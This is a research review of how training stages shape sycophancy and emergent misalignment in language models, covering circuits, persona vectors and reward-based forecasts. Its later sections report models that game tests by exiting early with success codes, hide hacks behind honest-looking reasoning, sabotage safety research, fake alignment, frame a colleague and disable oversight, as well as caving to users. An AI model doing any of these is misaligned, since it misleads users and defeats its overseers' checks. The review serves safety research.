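A forecaster first needs to know whether a base model is sycophantic at all, and early measurements disagreed. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RL from human feedback (RLHF) neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in large PaLM base models, and found that instruction tuning strengthened it. Also in 2023, the writer nostalgebraist reran one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy.

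*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) explains much of this disagreement by separating two behaviours in 13 checkpoints. One, measured in log-odds, is deference to a claim in the prompt, as in the question about air. There, A leads B by ln(80/10), or about 2.1, before the hint and trails by about 0.5 after it, so the hint shifts the log-odds by about 2.5. A model that started with a lead of 4 could shift by the same amount and keep its answer. Post-training made these leads two to twenty times larger, so tuned models often switched less even when the hint shifted their log-odds just as much.

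Every base model followed some speakers' claims more than others'. Yao and colleagues compared ten pairs of wordings, such as a professor's claim against one from a stranger who is usually wrong, across four datasets and five pairings of a base model with a released model trained from it. In 196 of 200 cases, the same wording had the stronger effect on both models. The base model would therefore have predicted well whose claims the released model follows most, but not how strongly it follows them. Much of the effect was also simple priming. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of a professor's claim that the answer was B.

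The other behaviour is giving up an answer during a conversation. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested mostly kept their correct answers, while released models gave up more than half of those they held least firmly. The tendency to give up answers was already present after SFT.

The line between the two stages is less clear in other tests. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 30 model lineages through 741 checkpoints and found that most gave way under pressure before post-training began. Huang and Cai wrote the model's first answer for it and labelled the speakers in plain text, which suits base models better than a chat format. In OLMo-3 7B, the tendency to give way more than doubled within 2,000 steps when the developers added instruction data late in pretraining. Some base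 models have evidently learned part of the assistant's role, so the label "base" alone is a poor guide to the starting frequency of sycophancy.

### A small set of heads

Gupta and colleagues tested four kinds of cue: a user's suggested answer, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and a worked example that gives the same question a wrong label. Researchers usually treat these as separate biases. If each had its own mechanism, no small set of heads could explain all four.

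To find the heads, the researchers took questions on which a cue had switched the model's answer from right to wrong. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output from the run without the cue, then did the same for the eight most effective heads together on other questions. This reversed 92% of the switches in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, while random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. The Llama figure may be slightly too high, because a fifth of its test cases had also been used to choose the heads. In the larger Qwen-2.5-14B, eight heads reversed only 44%.

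The heads also generalize across kinds of cue. In the two models the researchers tested, heads they chose using three kinds of cue reversed 60–98% of the switches caused by the fourth. But in four of five models, disabling the best single head they found reduced caving hardly more than disabling a random one.

Gupta and colleagues sort the heads into readers and writers. A reader attends mostly to the letter of the cued option, such as the B in "I think the answer is B". A writer attends mostly elsewhere, but patching it restores many right answers. There is only weak evidence that readers pick up the hint and writers pass it to the answer. The researchers tested this path only in Gemma-2-2b, where the writers also passed on the effect of random heads. The letter B also appears among the answer options, and readers attend to it more when the model is about to choose B anyway, so their attention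 partly reflects the answer already forming.

If post-training had built cue-following into these heads, restoring the base model's weights should have reduced it. To test this, the researchers copied the base model's query weights, which determine what a head looks for, and output weights, which determine what it passes on, into the same heads of tuned models. Caving changed little. It went from 80% to 81–82% in the SFT version of Tulu-3-8B, and from 100% to between 95% and 99% in Gemma-2-2b.

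Copying the first twelve layers of the SFT model into the base model raised its caving in chat format from 21% to 90%, so copying weights can change caving in this set-up. The test on the heads shows that their weights do not account for the difference between the models. The test is still limited, because a copied head receives its input from the tuned model's other layers, and post-training may have changed that input.

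### Switching the behaviour on in chat

Comparisons between base and tuned models depend heavily on the format of the prompt. In chat format, with markers for the user's and the assistant's turns, four of the six base models answered only 11–16% of questions correctly even without a cue. A model that rarely gives the right answer has few right answers to abandon. Both kinds of model can read plain text, so Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison there, using only questions that both models answered correctly without the cue:

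| Model | Caving in plain text: base | Tuned | Caving in chat format: base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 70% | 62% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71% | 25% | 2% | 37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 58% | 0% | 48% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51% | 19% | 46% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 25% | 8% | 20% | 15% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33% | 43% | 19% | 77% |

Tuning appears to create caving in Llama when tested in chat format, but in plain text it reduces caving that was already there. That reduction is statistically significant in four of the six models. OLMo-2 is the only one with an increase, which is no longer significant when the researchers score the text the model writes instead of the probabilities of the option letters.

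Very little training is needed to carry the behaviour into chat format. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama base model on 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues. On questions chosen because Meta's tuned Llama caves on them, caving rose from about 20% to between 86% and 94%. The full Tulu-3 SFT model, trained on 939,000 examples, reached 80%. Even 200 examples about code raised caving to 81–91%. Patching the eight heads identified in Meta's tuned model reversed 54–73% of the switches in the models trained on general examples, which means much of the new caving runs through the same heads.

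Some of this change appears without any training. When the researchers placed eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question, the base model's caving rate rose from 22% to 69%. The same text without the chat roles did not have this effect. Of 41 questions that the model answered correctly in both conditions, it caved on 19 with the roles and none without them.

A steering vector gave a similar result. The researchers computed it from the base model's activations with and without the dialogue turns, and adding it raised the caving rate from 18% to as much as 62%. A forecaster could have run this test before SFT, but adding the dialogue turns to the prompt and reading the answers would have been easier and just as informative.

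### What the last RL stage changes

Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 are open training pipelines whose developers released checkpoints from before and after the final RL stage. In both, that stage follows DPO and rewards answers that a program can verify. In 13 tests on models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, Gupta and colleagues gave the same questions to each pair of checkpoints. Susceptibility rose in 12 of the tests, and 11 of the increases remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The increases ranged from 0.009 to 0.116.

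Most of these tests were not planned in advance. An earlier, planned test used strongly worded cues, but Tulu already gave in to two of the three strongest wordings 98–100% of the time before RL, leaving little or no room for an increase. The researchers then wrote milder cues, which produced clearer differences. Falling confidence does not seem to explain the increases, since the models' confidence without a cue did not change reliably.

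Susceptibility increased in every test except the one on the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, where it changed by −0.001. RL had barely altered this model, whose weights changed 45 times less, relative to their size, than those of the 8-billion-parameter version. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether RL strengthens cue-following in large models.

To locate the change, the researchers swapped attention patterns between the checkpoints from before and after RL. An attention pattern records how strongly each head attends to each earlier token. They ran each checkpoint with its own weights, but in six middle layers they replaced its attention patterns with those the other checkpoint produced on the same prompt. The swap moved susceptibility 72% and 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level in the two directions for Tulu-3-8B, and 61% and 62% of the way for OLMo-2-7B.

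The researchers had decided beforehand that swapping the middle layers should move more than twice as much of the difference as swapping any control set. Tulu failed this test because two random sets of layers moved 63–74%. Both included layer 17, which contains the main writer head. For each pipeline, the researchers then drew 20 new random sets that excluded every layer with a known reader or writer, and each set moved less than 30%. This supports their view that the change runs through the circuit's part of the network, but they tested the role of layer 17 on the same questions where they had noticed it. On two held-out kinds of cue, the swap moved 48–78% of the difference in the three cases where the difference was measurable.

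The researchers list 13 criteria that they set in advance and that their results did not meet. They recorded the criteria in their own log, which has no external timestamps.

When the researchers adjusted only how strongly the reader heads attended to the cue, the heads' attention changed as intended, but Tulu's susceptibility did not move towards that of the other checkpoint. In OLMo, the same adjustment closed just over a third of the gap in susceptibility between the checkpoints. The reader heads are the easiest part of the circuit to interpret, but monitoring them during training would have given a poor picture of what RL was doing in Tulu.

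The circuit also explains much less outside multiple-choice questions. On open trivia questions, patching it reversed 16% of the switches in Gemma-2-2b and 7% in Llama-3.1-8B, where the best random set reversed 5%. But when a user challenged an answer the model had already given, patching reversed 75% of the retractions in Gemma and 44% in Llama. Most harmful flattery is free text, so even a perfect forecast of this circuit's strength might not predict how much a chatbot flatters its users.

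### What the circuit would have forecast

Suppose a forecaster had found these heads in the Llama-3.1-8B base model and predicted that post-training would strengthen cue-following. Tulu's last RL stage would have supported the prediction. But Meta trained an assistant from the same base model, and its susceptibility was 0.15 to 0.16 lower than the final Tulu checkpoint's. Both models started with the same circuit, so it cannot explain the difference. In plain text, the prediction would have been wrong for most of the models in the table above.

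The circuit shows what can be amplified, but the direction depends on the training recipe. The circuit would therefore have been more useful for predicting how a change would happen. It suggested that several apparently separate biases might move together, and they did. When Gupta and colleagues split the RL results by model and kind of cue, susceptibility rose in 19 of 20 cases. A forecaster who knew that suggested answers had become more persuasive could reasonably have expected irrelevant facts to become more persuasive too.

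Nobody has yet tried to find this circuit from a base model alone. Gupta and colleagues identified the heads in tuned models and did not patch individual heads in the base models, so their causal evidence for base models is only at the level of whole layers. Resetting the most effective attention layer removed about half of the caving in both base and tuned models, and that layer was the same in three of five base-tuned pairs.

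### When the reward favours agreement

Predicting whether RL will increase or decrease sycophancy requires a measure of how agreeing with the user affects the reward. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive such a measure from the formula for the KL-regularised optimum. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the answers into those that agree with the belief and those that do not.

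Let p be the share of the starting checkpoint's answers that agree. Let $m_1$ be the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, and $m_0$ the same average over the rest, where r is the reward and β the strength of the penalty on drift. The change in the share of agreeing answers is then

$$p_{\text{new}} - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$, or equivalently, when agreement and the exponentiated reward have a positive covariance among the starting checkpoint's own answers. When β is large, training moves the model only slightly, and agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the other answers. This is the same condition for the direction of change as in the Beam equation.

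When optimisation is stronger, average reward can wrongly predict which behaviour will increase. Suppose a user wrongly believes that muscle turns into fat, and the model agrees in 20% of its answers. Each agreeing answer scores 1. Nine in ten corrections are clumsy and score 0, while one in ten is excellent and scores 3. Corrections average 0.3, so the averages suggest that agreement will increase. With β = 2, it rises from 20% to 23%. With β = 0.5, it falls to 4%, because the exponential gives the excellent corrections far more weight. A training run too short to sample and reinforce those corrections might still amplify agreement.

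Shapira and colleagues also point out that the factor p(1−p) is close to zero when a model is sure of its answer whatever the user thinks, and conclude that such a model is largely protected. This is true only while the reward difference is modest compared with β. A large enough difference can make a rare behaviour common, as in the earlier example of a behaviour that starts at one attempt in a thousand.

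In RLHF, the reward comes from a model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Shapira and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one. Raters can therefore choose agreement in most comparisons even when the learned reward favours correction on average. Suppose that raters prefer the agreeing answer to a correction 60% of the time in nine out of ten cases, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is dangerously wrong. They choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so correction earns the higher average reward.

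To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took prompts containing a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to an earlier answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers when told to agree and 64 when told to be accurate. They scored the answers with three open reward models. The answers written to agree had the higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts, and the proportion was similar for reward models of very different sizes.

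They then tested whether the gap predicts the direction of change. A separate model wrote several answers to each prompt, and they kept the highest-reward answer, a procedure called best-of-N. As the number of candidates grew, the kept answers became more sycophantic where the gap had favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it had favoured correction. This comes close to a forecast, since the researchers measured the gap on one model's answers and tested it on another's. However, the same kind of reward score both defined the groups and chose the answers, and best-of-N does not train the model.

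The evidence from actual RL is weaker. A checkpoint trained with PPO was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts than the SFT model it came from. The reward favoured correction on most of those prompts, so someone who only counted prompts would probably have expected less sycophancy. The size of the reward gap on each prompt and the starting rate of agreement also matter.

Tone may also have affected the measured gaps, because answers written to support the user are likely to sound warmer and the researchers did not control for sentiment or length. A forecaster could reduce this problem by scoring answers that the starting checkpoint writes without special instructions, although some prompts might then yield few agreeing answers.

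The condition also has to be checked separately for each form of sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tracked three forms in a model during RL training on a reward based on human preferences. The model increasingly adjusted its feedback and factual answers to suit the user, but there was no clear trend in how often it repeated a user's mistake.

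The increases in Tulu and OLMo are harder to explain, because their last RL stage rewarded verifiably correct answers. A forecaster who applied such a reward to prompts with misleading hints would have given zero reward to every answer that followed the hint. The condition would then have predicted less caving, but Gupta and colleagues found more. The change most likely came from training on other prompts, as with Beam's needless follow-up questions. For example, a reward for using every detail of a problem might also strengthen attention to a hint, though nobody has tested this. The shared circuit could plausibly produce such a side effect. To forecast it, researchers would have to show before training that successful attempts at the RL problems rely more heavily on the same middle-layer attention.

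### Which questions a model gives way on

Two models can be equally sycophantic on average but change their answers under pressure on different questions. Huang and Cai measured this pattern across 240 short moral dilemmas. They wrote an initial verdict for the model, had the user object, and recorded how much more likely the model was to change its verdict than after a neutral remark. They tested how well the pattern at an earlier checkpoint predicted the pattern in the released model, beyond what they could predict from its answers without pressure. A score of 0 means the earlier pattern did not improve the prediction, and 1 means it removed all the remaining error.

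When developers had used SFT and DPO, the base model poorly predicted how the released model would respond to a user's opposing opinion. For the six released models in the main comparison, the base model scored at most 0.15 as a predictor, other models trained from the same base scored at most 0.44, and the DPO checkpoint scored 0.85–0.98. In most pipelines, RL after DPO left the pattern of responses largely unchanged, so anyone forecasting RL's effect on particular questions could start by assuming no change. OLMo-2 32B was an exception because most of its pattern formed during RL.

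Five versions of OLMo-3 7B went straight from pretraining to RL, and there the base model predicted much more:

| RL training | Base model's score, plain speaker labels | Base model's score, chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Code | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| General | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Mixed | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Instruction following | 0.33 | 0.05 |

These scores cover 13 forms of pressure. RL on mathematics mostly preserved the base model's pattern, while RL on following instructions replaced much of it. Rewards for obeying the prompt may also change how a model treats a user's opinion, which could explain the difference, but the five runs may differ in other ways, including how much training changed the model. The base model's answers in chat format were also worse predictors in every case.

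Huang and Cai then checked whether activations improved these predictions. They trained a linear readout on activations from about three-quarters of the way through the network. Activations from the base model improved the score by 0.07 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 models and by 0.17–0.18 for the 32-billion-parameter ones. Activations from the DPO checkpoint added at most 0.02, because its answers already predicted almost everything. Activations from unrelated models also helped a little, so some of the improvement was not specific to the model's own history.

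The researchers fitted the predictors to the released model's responses on some of the questions and tested them on the rest, so these scores are not forecasts. In one practical test that avoids this problem, they used only the answer probabilities of Tulu-3 70B's DPO checkpoint to list the fifth of the questions on which it gave way most under pressure. After RL, 90% of those questions were also among the fifth on which the final model gave way most, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

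## Character directions and side effects of training

Training can change how a model behaves on questions unrelated to the training tasks. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. They called this emergent misalignment. Most of it disappeared when the training prompts said the same code was for a security course, so the code alone could not explain it.

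One explanation is that the model learned to imitate many characters during pretraining, and narrow training on bad behaviour strengthens a malicious one. If so, a forecaster could look for that character in the starting model and check whether the planned training would strengthen it.

### Building a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a character trait. Chen and colleagues introduced the usual recipe in *Persona Vectors* (2025). To find the vector for evil, researchers have a model answer questions under prompts that ask it to be malicious and under prompts that ask it to be harmless. A judge model discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the requested trait. The researchers average the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

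$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{opposite}}$$

Chen and colleagues built vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (inventing facts) in two small instruction-tuned models. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that adding a vector strengthened its trait and subtracting the vector weakened it. The paper also notes that the vectors tend to shift together during fine-tuning, so a reading on one is not independent evidence about its trait.

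Malicious and harmless answers also differ in wording, and this difference can affect the vector. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) avoided this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by having the model read the same response after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as careful. The resulting directions overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects, including code, and about 82% of what they shared lay outside a comparable set of directions for writing style.

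Persona vectors appear very early in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. Base models are not trained to follow instructions about their own character, so the researchers described a fictional person called Alex and asked what Alex would do in various situations. They found usable vectors within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The directions may exist even earlier, since the method only works once the model can write coherent text. Steering with the evil vector reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while steering with the humour vector barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

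Vectors from the first 100 billion tokens of training still steered the finished base model and its post-trained versions, though later vectors generally worked better on the final assistant. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, so a direction can change a lot and still be usable. The result was weaker in a second model, Apertus-8B, where evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the post-trained version.

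Steering had modest effects even at its best. In one comparison of ways to extract the evil vector, steering raised the average evil score from under 2 out of 100 to between about 6 and 27, depending on the extraction method and test style.

These vectors show that a base model can represent an evil character, but nearly every large model trained on human text probably can. Their presence therefore doesn't distinguish the training runs that will produce a malicious assistant from those that won't. Forecasting this also requires looking at the training signal.

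### Forecasting from fixed training data

Chen and colleagues proposed a measure called the projection difference. It takes four steps:

1. Run the starting model over each training response and project its average activation onto the persona vector, which gives one number for how strongly the response expresses the trait.
2. Have the starting model write its own response to the same prompt, and project that too.
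3. Subtract the second number from the first and average over the dataset.
4. Fine-tune on the dataset, measure how much more often the model shows the trait on separate questions, and compare this shift with the projection difference across many datasets.

In symbols, with training response $y_i$ and the model's own response $y_i'$ to prompt $x_i$,

$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,y_i')\right]\cdot\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

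where $a$ is the average activation over the response. Suppose the training responses average 3.0 on the evil vector. If the prompts are about crime and the model's own responses average 2.8, training on the dataset should change little. If its own responses average 0.5, the dataset differs much more from what the model would have written, and the forecast is a large shift.

Researchers can calculate this before any training. But Chen and colleagues tested it on supervised fine-tuning, where the responses are fixed in advance, so their results are not evidence that it works for RL.

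Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea more broadly in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They fine-tuned four base models with SFT or DPO to follow one of 49 values, such as those in Anthropic's constitution for its models, and measured how each run changed the model's adherence to 66 values. They then checked whether values with similar representations in the starting model also changed together. The best activation-based methods, including persona vectors, reached a rank correlation of 0.45. Comparing written descriptions of the values gave 0.05. Comparing the text of example responses did much better than comparing descriptions, but significantly worse than the best activation-based methods.

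This is some of the clearest evidence that internals can improve a forecast of side effects. But a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the researchers estimate that a method of this kind could reach about 0.89. The comparison is also symmetric for each pair of values, so it can't predict that training on honesty will affect kindness more than training on kindness will affect honesty.

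Predicting the size of a side effect is harder still. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method that predicts unintended behaviour from a dataset before fine-tuning. In one test on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, it predicted a rate of 23.2%, but the rate after training was 63.4%. The method was still useful as a warning, because filters based on keywords and meaning predicted nothing.

Nadaf tried to forecast the effects of training on insecure code from the first update. For each of 75 groups of test prompts, Nadaf calculated how far that update would raise the probability of a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one. These predictions correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes measured at checkpoints up to step 375.

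That correlation would have given a developer little help in choosing between datasets, because it mostly shows which prompts training shifts easily. Training on insecure code shifted the same prompts as training on that code framed as educational. The first update on ordinary chat pointed slightly more towards misaligned answers than the first update on insecure code. After training, the judge found misaligned answers in 1.8–5.2% of cases for insecure code and 4.5–8.0% for educational code, whereas Betley and colleagues had found more misalignment with insecure code.

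Nadaf's interventions give stronger evidence that the persona directions matter. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no such effect. But removing the persona directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so they may be necessary for that behaviour as well as for its spread.

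The format of the data matters too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment training in four open models strengthened features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm and manipulation. Fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic instruction-response pairs made from the same content did. A forecast based only on how sinister the content is would miss this difference.

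Once training has started, a model's outputs are a strong alternative to its internals for predicting side effects. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and tested them in others. They converted the rate of such answers in each subject with the probit function, which gives the point on a standard normal distribution below which that proportion falls. On this scale, the rate in the new subject rose roughly in a straight line with the rate in the training subject, and much the same line fitted different models, learning rates and training lengths. When they left one model out and predicted its results from the others, the median share of variation explained was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice.

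A forecaster could combine this line with an equation like Beam's, using the equation to predict how common a behaviour becomes on the training tasks and the line to predict how far it spreads. Nobody has shown that the same lines hold under RL, and they don't always hold under SFT. Training only the last few layers made unsafe advice spread less, and unsafe sports advice carried over to medicine much less in OLMo-3 7B than in the other models.

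### What happens when RL teaches a model to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic linked emergent misalignment to RL in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They trained models on coding tasks that could be cheated on, taken from Anthropic's RL environments. The models learned about the hacks either from the prompt or from synthetic documents added to their earlier training. After learning to hack, the models also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious actors, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. The evidence was mainly behavioural, so we can't tell from it whether a persona vector measured beforehand would have predicted these effects.

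In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. They trained two OLMo-3 and two GPT-OSS models on programming problems with three loopholes, such as ending the test process early with a code that signals success. In one version, they described the loopholes in the prompt and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to hack under most settings.

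Misalignment was much less consistent. In the most misaligned of these runs, the misalignment rate averaged only 4–6% across the evaluations, although OLMo-3 32B framed a human colleague for wrongdoing in 27% of trials in one scenario. When the models learned of the loopholes from documents instead, OLMo-3 7B framed the colleague in up to 65% of trials, while neither GPT-OSS model learned to hack. A forecast that reward hacking produces a generally evil model would have been wrong for most of the evaluations. The researchers did not measure activations, so we can't tell from these runs whether the models with stronger side effects had moved further along an evil direction.

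They found that with a stronger KL penalty, some models learned to hack while their written reasoning still appeared to solve the problem honestly. These models showed less misalignment. If the reasoning text looks innocent, averaging activations over the whole response could dilute any sign of the hack.

A second replication found a clearer effect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so the model could pass them only by cheating. Misalignment rose at about the time the model began to hack, and it did not rise in runs that never learned to hack. An inoculation prompt, which told the model during training that hacking was acceptable in this case, prevented the rise almost entirely. Golechha and colleagues had not found a clear benefit from such prompts.

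Jose and Stastny then tried to make the model safe before RL by training it on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as helpful to developers. After this training, the model's answers endorsed hacking and defended it when challenged. Once the model had learned to hack through RL, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. Someone who had questioned the model before RL would probably have predicted that the documents would reduce misalignment, so a model's answers about a behaviour can be a misleading guide to how learning that behaviour will change it.

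OpenAI's experiments also suggest that the outcome depends on the kind of reward. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used RL to reward o3-mini for insecure code or for bad advice on health, law or car repair, and saw broad misalignment. Another model in the o3-mini family learned to cheat on about 80% of real programming tasks but scored 0% on the same misalignment test, though it became more willing to disable safety oversight and to state answers it had no tools to find.

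Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from GPT-4o's pretraining text to find a "toxic persona" feature that separated their misaligned models from the others. They found it by comparing models before and after fine-tuning, so at first it explained the misalignment after the fact. It also gave some advance warning when they mixed bad examples into good ones. The feature became more active at 5% bad data, while the model's answers became misaligned only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to hack from fixed examples through SFT, but they did not report the feature's activity in the o3-mini model that had learned to hack through RL.

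In these experiments, the starting model mattered more under RL than under SFT. A version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version, whereas safety training made little difference when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad examples. Safety training probably makes some harmful answers too rare for RL to reinforce.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, tried to predict such differences from the models' outputs. They ran GRPO on 11 chat models in three settings where half of the simulated users rewarded answers that told them what they wanted to hear. Larger models exploited these users less as life coaches, but more when giving general advice or discussing politics. Of seven safety benchmarks, only the sycophancy benchmark was a strong predictor, and only in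 the general advice setting.

The researchers also conclude that a model's first responses do not reveal its later behaviour. Three Qwen models all began with no measurable tendency to target these users, yet the smallest of them later overtook models smaller than itself. This evidence against sampling is weaker than it seems, because the researchers' larger check compared the initial tendency with model size and benchmark scores, not with harm after training. The check also measured only how much more harmful the first answers to these users were on average, not whether the more harmful answers earned more reward.

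### From fixed data to a model's own attempts

The projection difference fails when a model generates its own training data. At the start of RL, the training responses are the model's own responses, so the two averages are equal and their difference is zero. Taken literally, the method would predict that RL never changes a model's character.

The method can be repaired by including the reward. When a model trains on its own text with equal weight on every response, the pushes cancel on average. In GRPO they don't cancel, because each attempt has a different advantage. If $P_i$ is the projection of attempt $i$ onto the persona vector and $A_i$ is its advantage, the natural replacement is

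$$\Delta P_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i P_i$$

For example, suppose four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0, so their advantages are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, and their projections onto the evil vector are 2.0, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. The measure is then 0.28, so the update should push the model towards evil. If the passing attempt's projection were 0.5 instead, the measure would be zero. When rewards are pass-or-fail and advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, the measure equals p(1−p) times the gap between the average projections of passing and failing attempts, where p is the pass rate. It is therefore a version of the selective advantage for a trait that varies by degree.

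No published study seems to have calculated this for persona vectors before an RL run and compared it with the outcome. Zhu and colleagues did something similar with a different direction, finding that higher-advantage answers looked more like thinking-mode text and that RL moved the model towards that mode. Other recent work uses related tools for different purposes. *VSPO* (2026) adds steering vectors to GRPO to shape behaviour, and *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that scores for a model's reasoning about its reward predict misalignment across RL checkpoints.

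*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) projects the answers of RL-trained models onto seven persona vectors, but only after training. The answers stayed within about 0.3 of the starting point on every trait, whereas training a model to imitate responses caused large shifts. The RL-trained models were learning to give advice, with no known loophole to exploit, so a model that learns to cheat could still shift much more.

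Character directions found before RL probably survive it well enough to use. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained a hacking detector on GPT-OSS-20B before RL, when the model almost never hacked. They used the model's activations as it processed examples of hacking and honest work written by another model. They then applied the unchanged detector to a version that Golechha and colleagues had trained with RL. Among 553 responses, it flagged every hacked one and raised 14 false alarms, ten of them on responses that contained reasoning about exploits. The detector recognised hacking once it occurred, but its readings before RL would not have shown that hacking was about to become common.

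Rare behaviours remain a problem. If the model never hacks in the first few hundred attempts, the reward-weighted projection contains no information about hacking, however strongly the model associates hacking with evil. A forecaster could have another model write some hacks, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did, and project those. This would predict how the model's character would shift if RL made the hack common, but someone would still have to predict whether the hack becomes common.

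The size of the shift would be harder to predict under RL than under SFT, because the model's attempts change throughout the run. It also depends on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Objective Matters* (2026) found that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with a KL penalty caused almost no measurable change in its dark personality traits, such as narcissism. Two RL runs could therefore have the same projection at step 0 and end with very different side effects.

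Inoculation prompts, which permit hacking, offer a good test of whether the method works under RL. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained with such a prompt hacked just as models trained without it did, but they did not become broadly misaligned. A forecaster could have the starting model read the same hacks with and without the prompt and compare the projections onto the evil vector. If the projections were equally high, the vector would have failed to predict the most important difference between the two runs.

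## Estimating the chance of rare reward hacks before they appear

To predict whether RL will make a hack common, a forecaster first needs to know how often the model already produces it. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, Qwen 3 4B used the test-overriding trick in 0.09% of attempts before training. At that rate, a sample of 500 attempts would contain no example about 64% of the time. But the training run generated 51,200 attempts, enough for about 46 examples even if the rate had never risen.

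Other hacks start out even rarer. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied 14 kinds of empty answer that fool automated judges, such as stray punctuation or a bare claim to be correct. They found 19 such answers in 174,760 responses by Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to math problems, or about one in 9,200.

The rate can also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured this for harmful requests. It estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in 7 million chance of answering one question harmfully, but about a one in 700 chance for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings. A rate measured on one set of prompts may therefore be badly wrong for the prompts used in RL.

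### Sampling from an altered copy

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event by drawing samples from a second distribution, in which the event is more common, and then correcting for the difference. For a language model, the second distribution can come from an altered copy of the model. If $p(y)$ is the probability of a text under the original model and $q(y)$ its probability under the copy, the estimate from $m$ samples is

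$$\hat{P}(\text{hack}) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

where $h_i$ is 1 if sample $i$ ends in a hack and 0 otherwise.

The copy only has to write the opening of each response, called the prefix, and the original model can write the rest. The correction then needs only the prefix's probability under each model. Suppose a prefix has a probability of $10^{-6}$ under the original model and $10^{-2}$ under the copy, and the original model hacks in 10% of its continuations. The weight is the ratio of the two probabilities, $10^{-4}$, so each sample with this prefix contributes $10^{-5}$ on average. The copy writes the prefix in one sample out of 100, so the prefix adds $10^{-7}$ to the estimate. This is correct because the original model writes the prefix once in a million attempts and hacks in a tenth of those.

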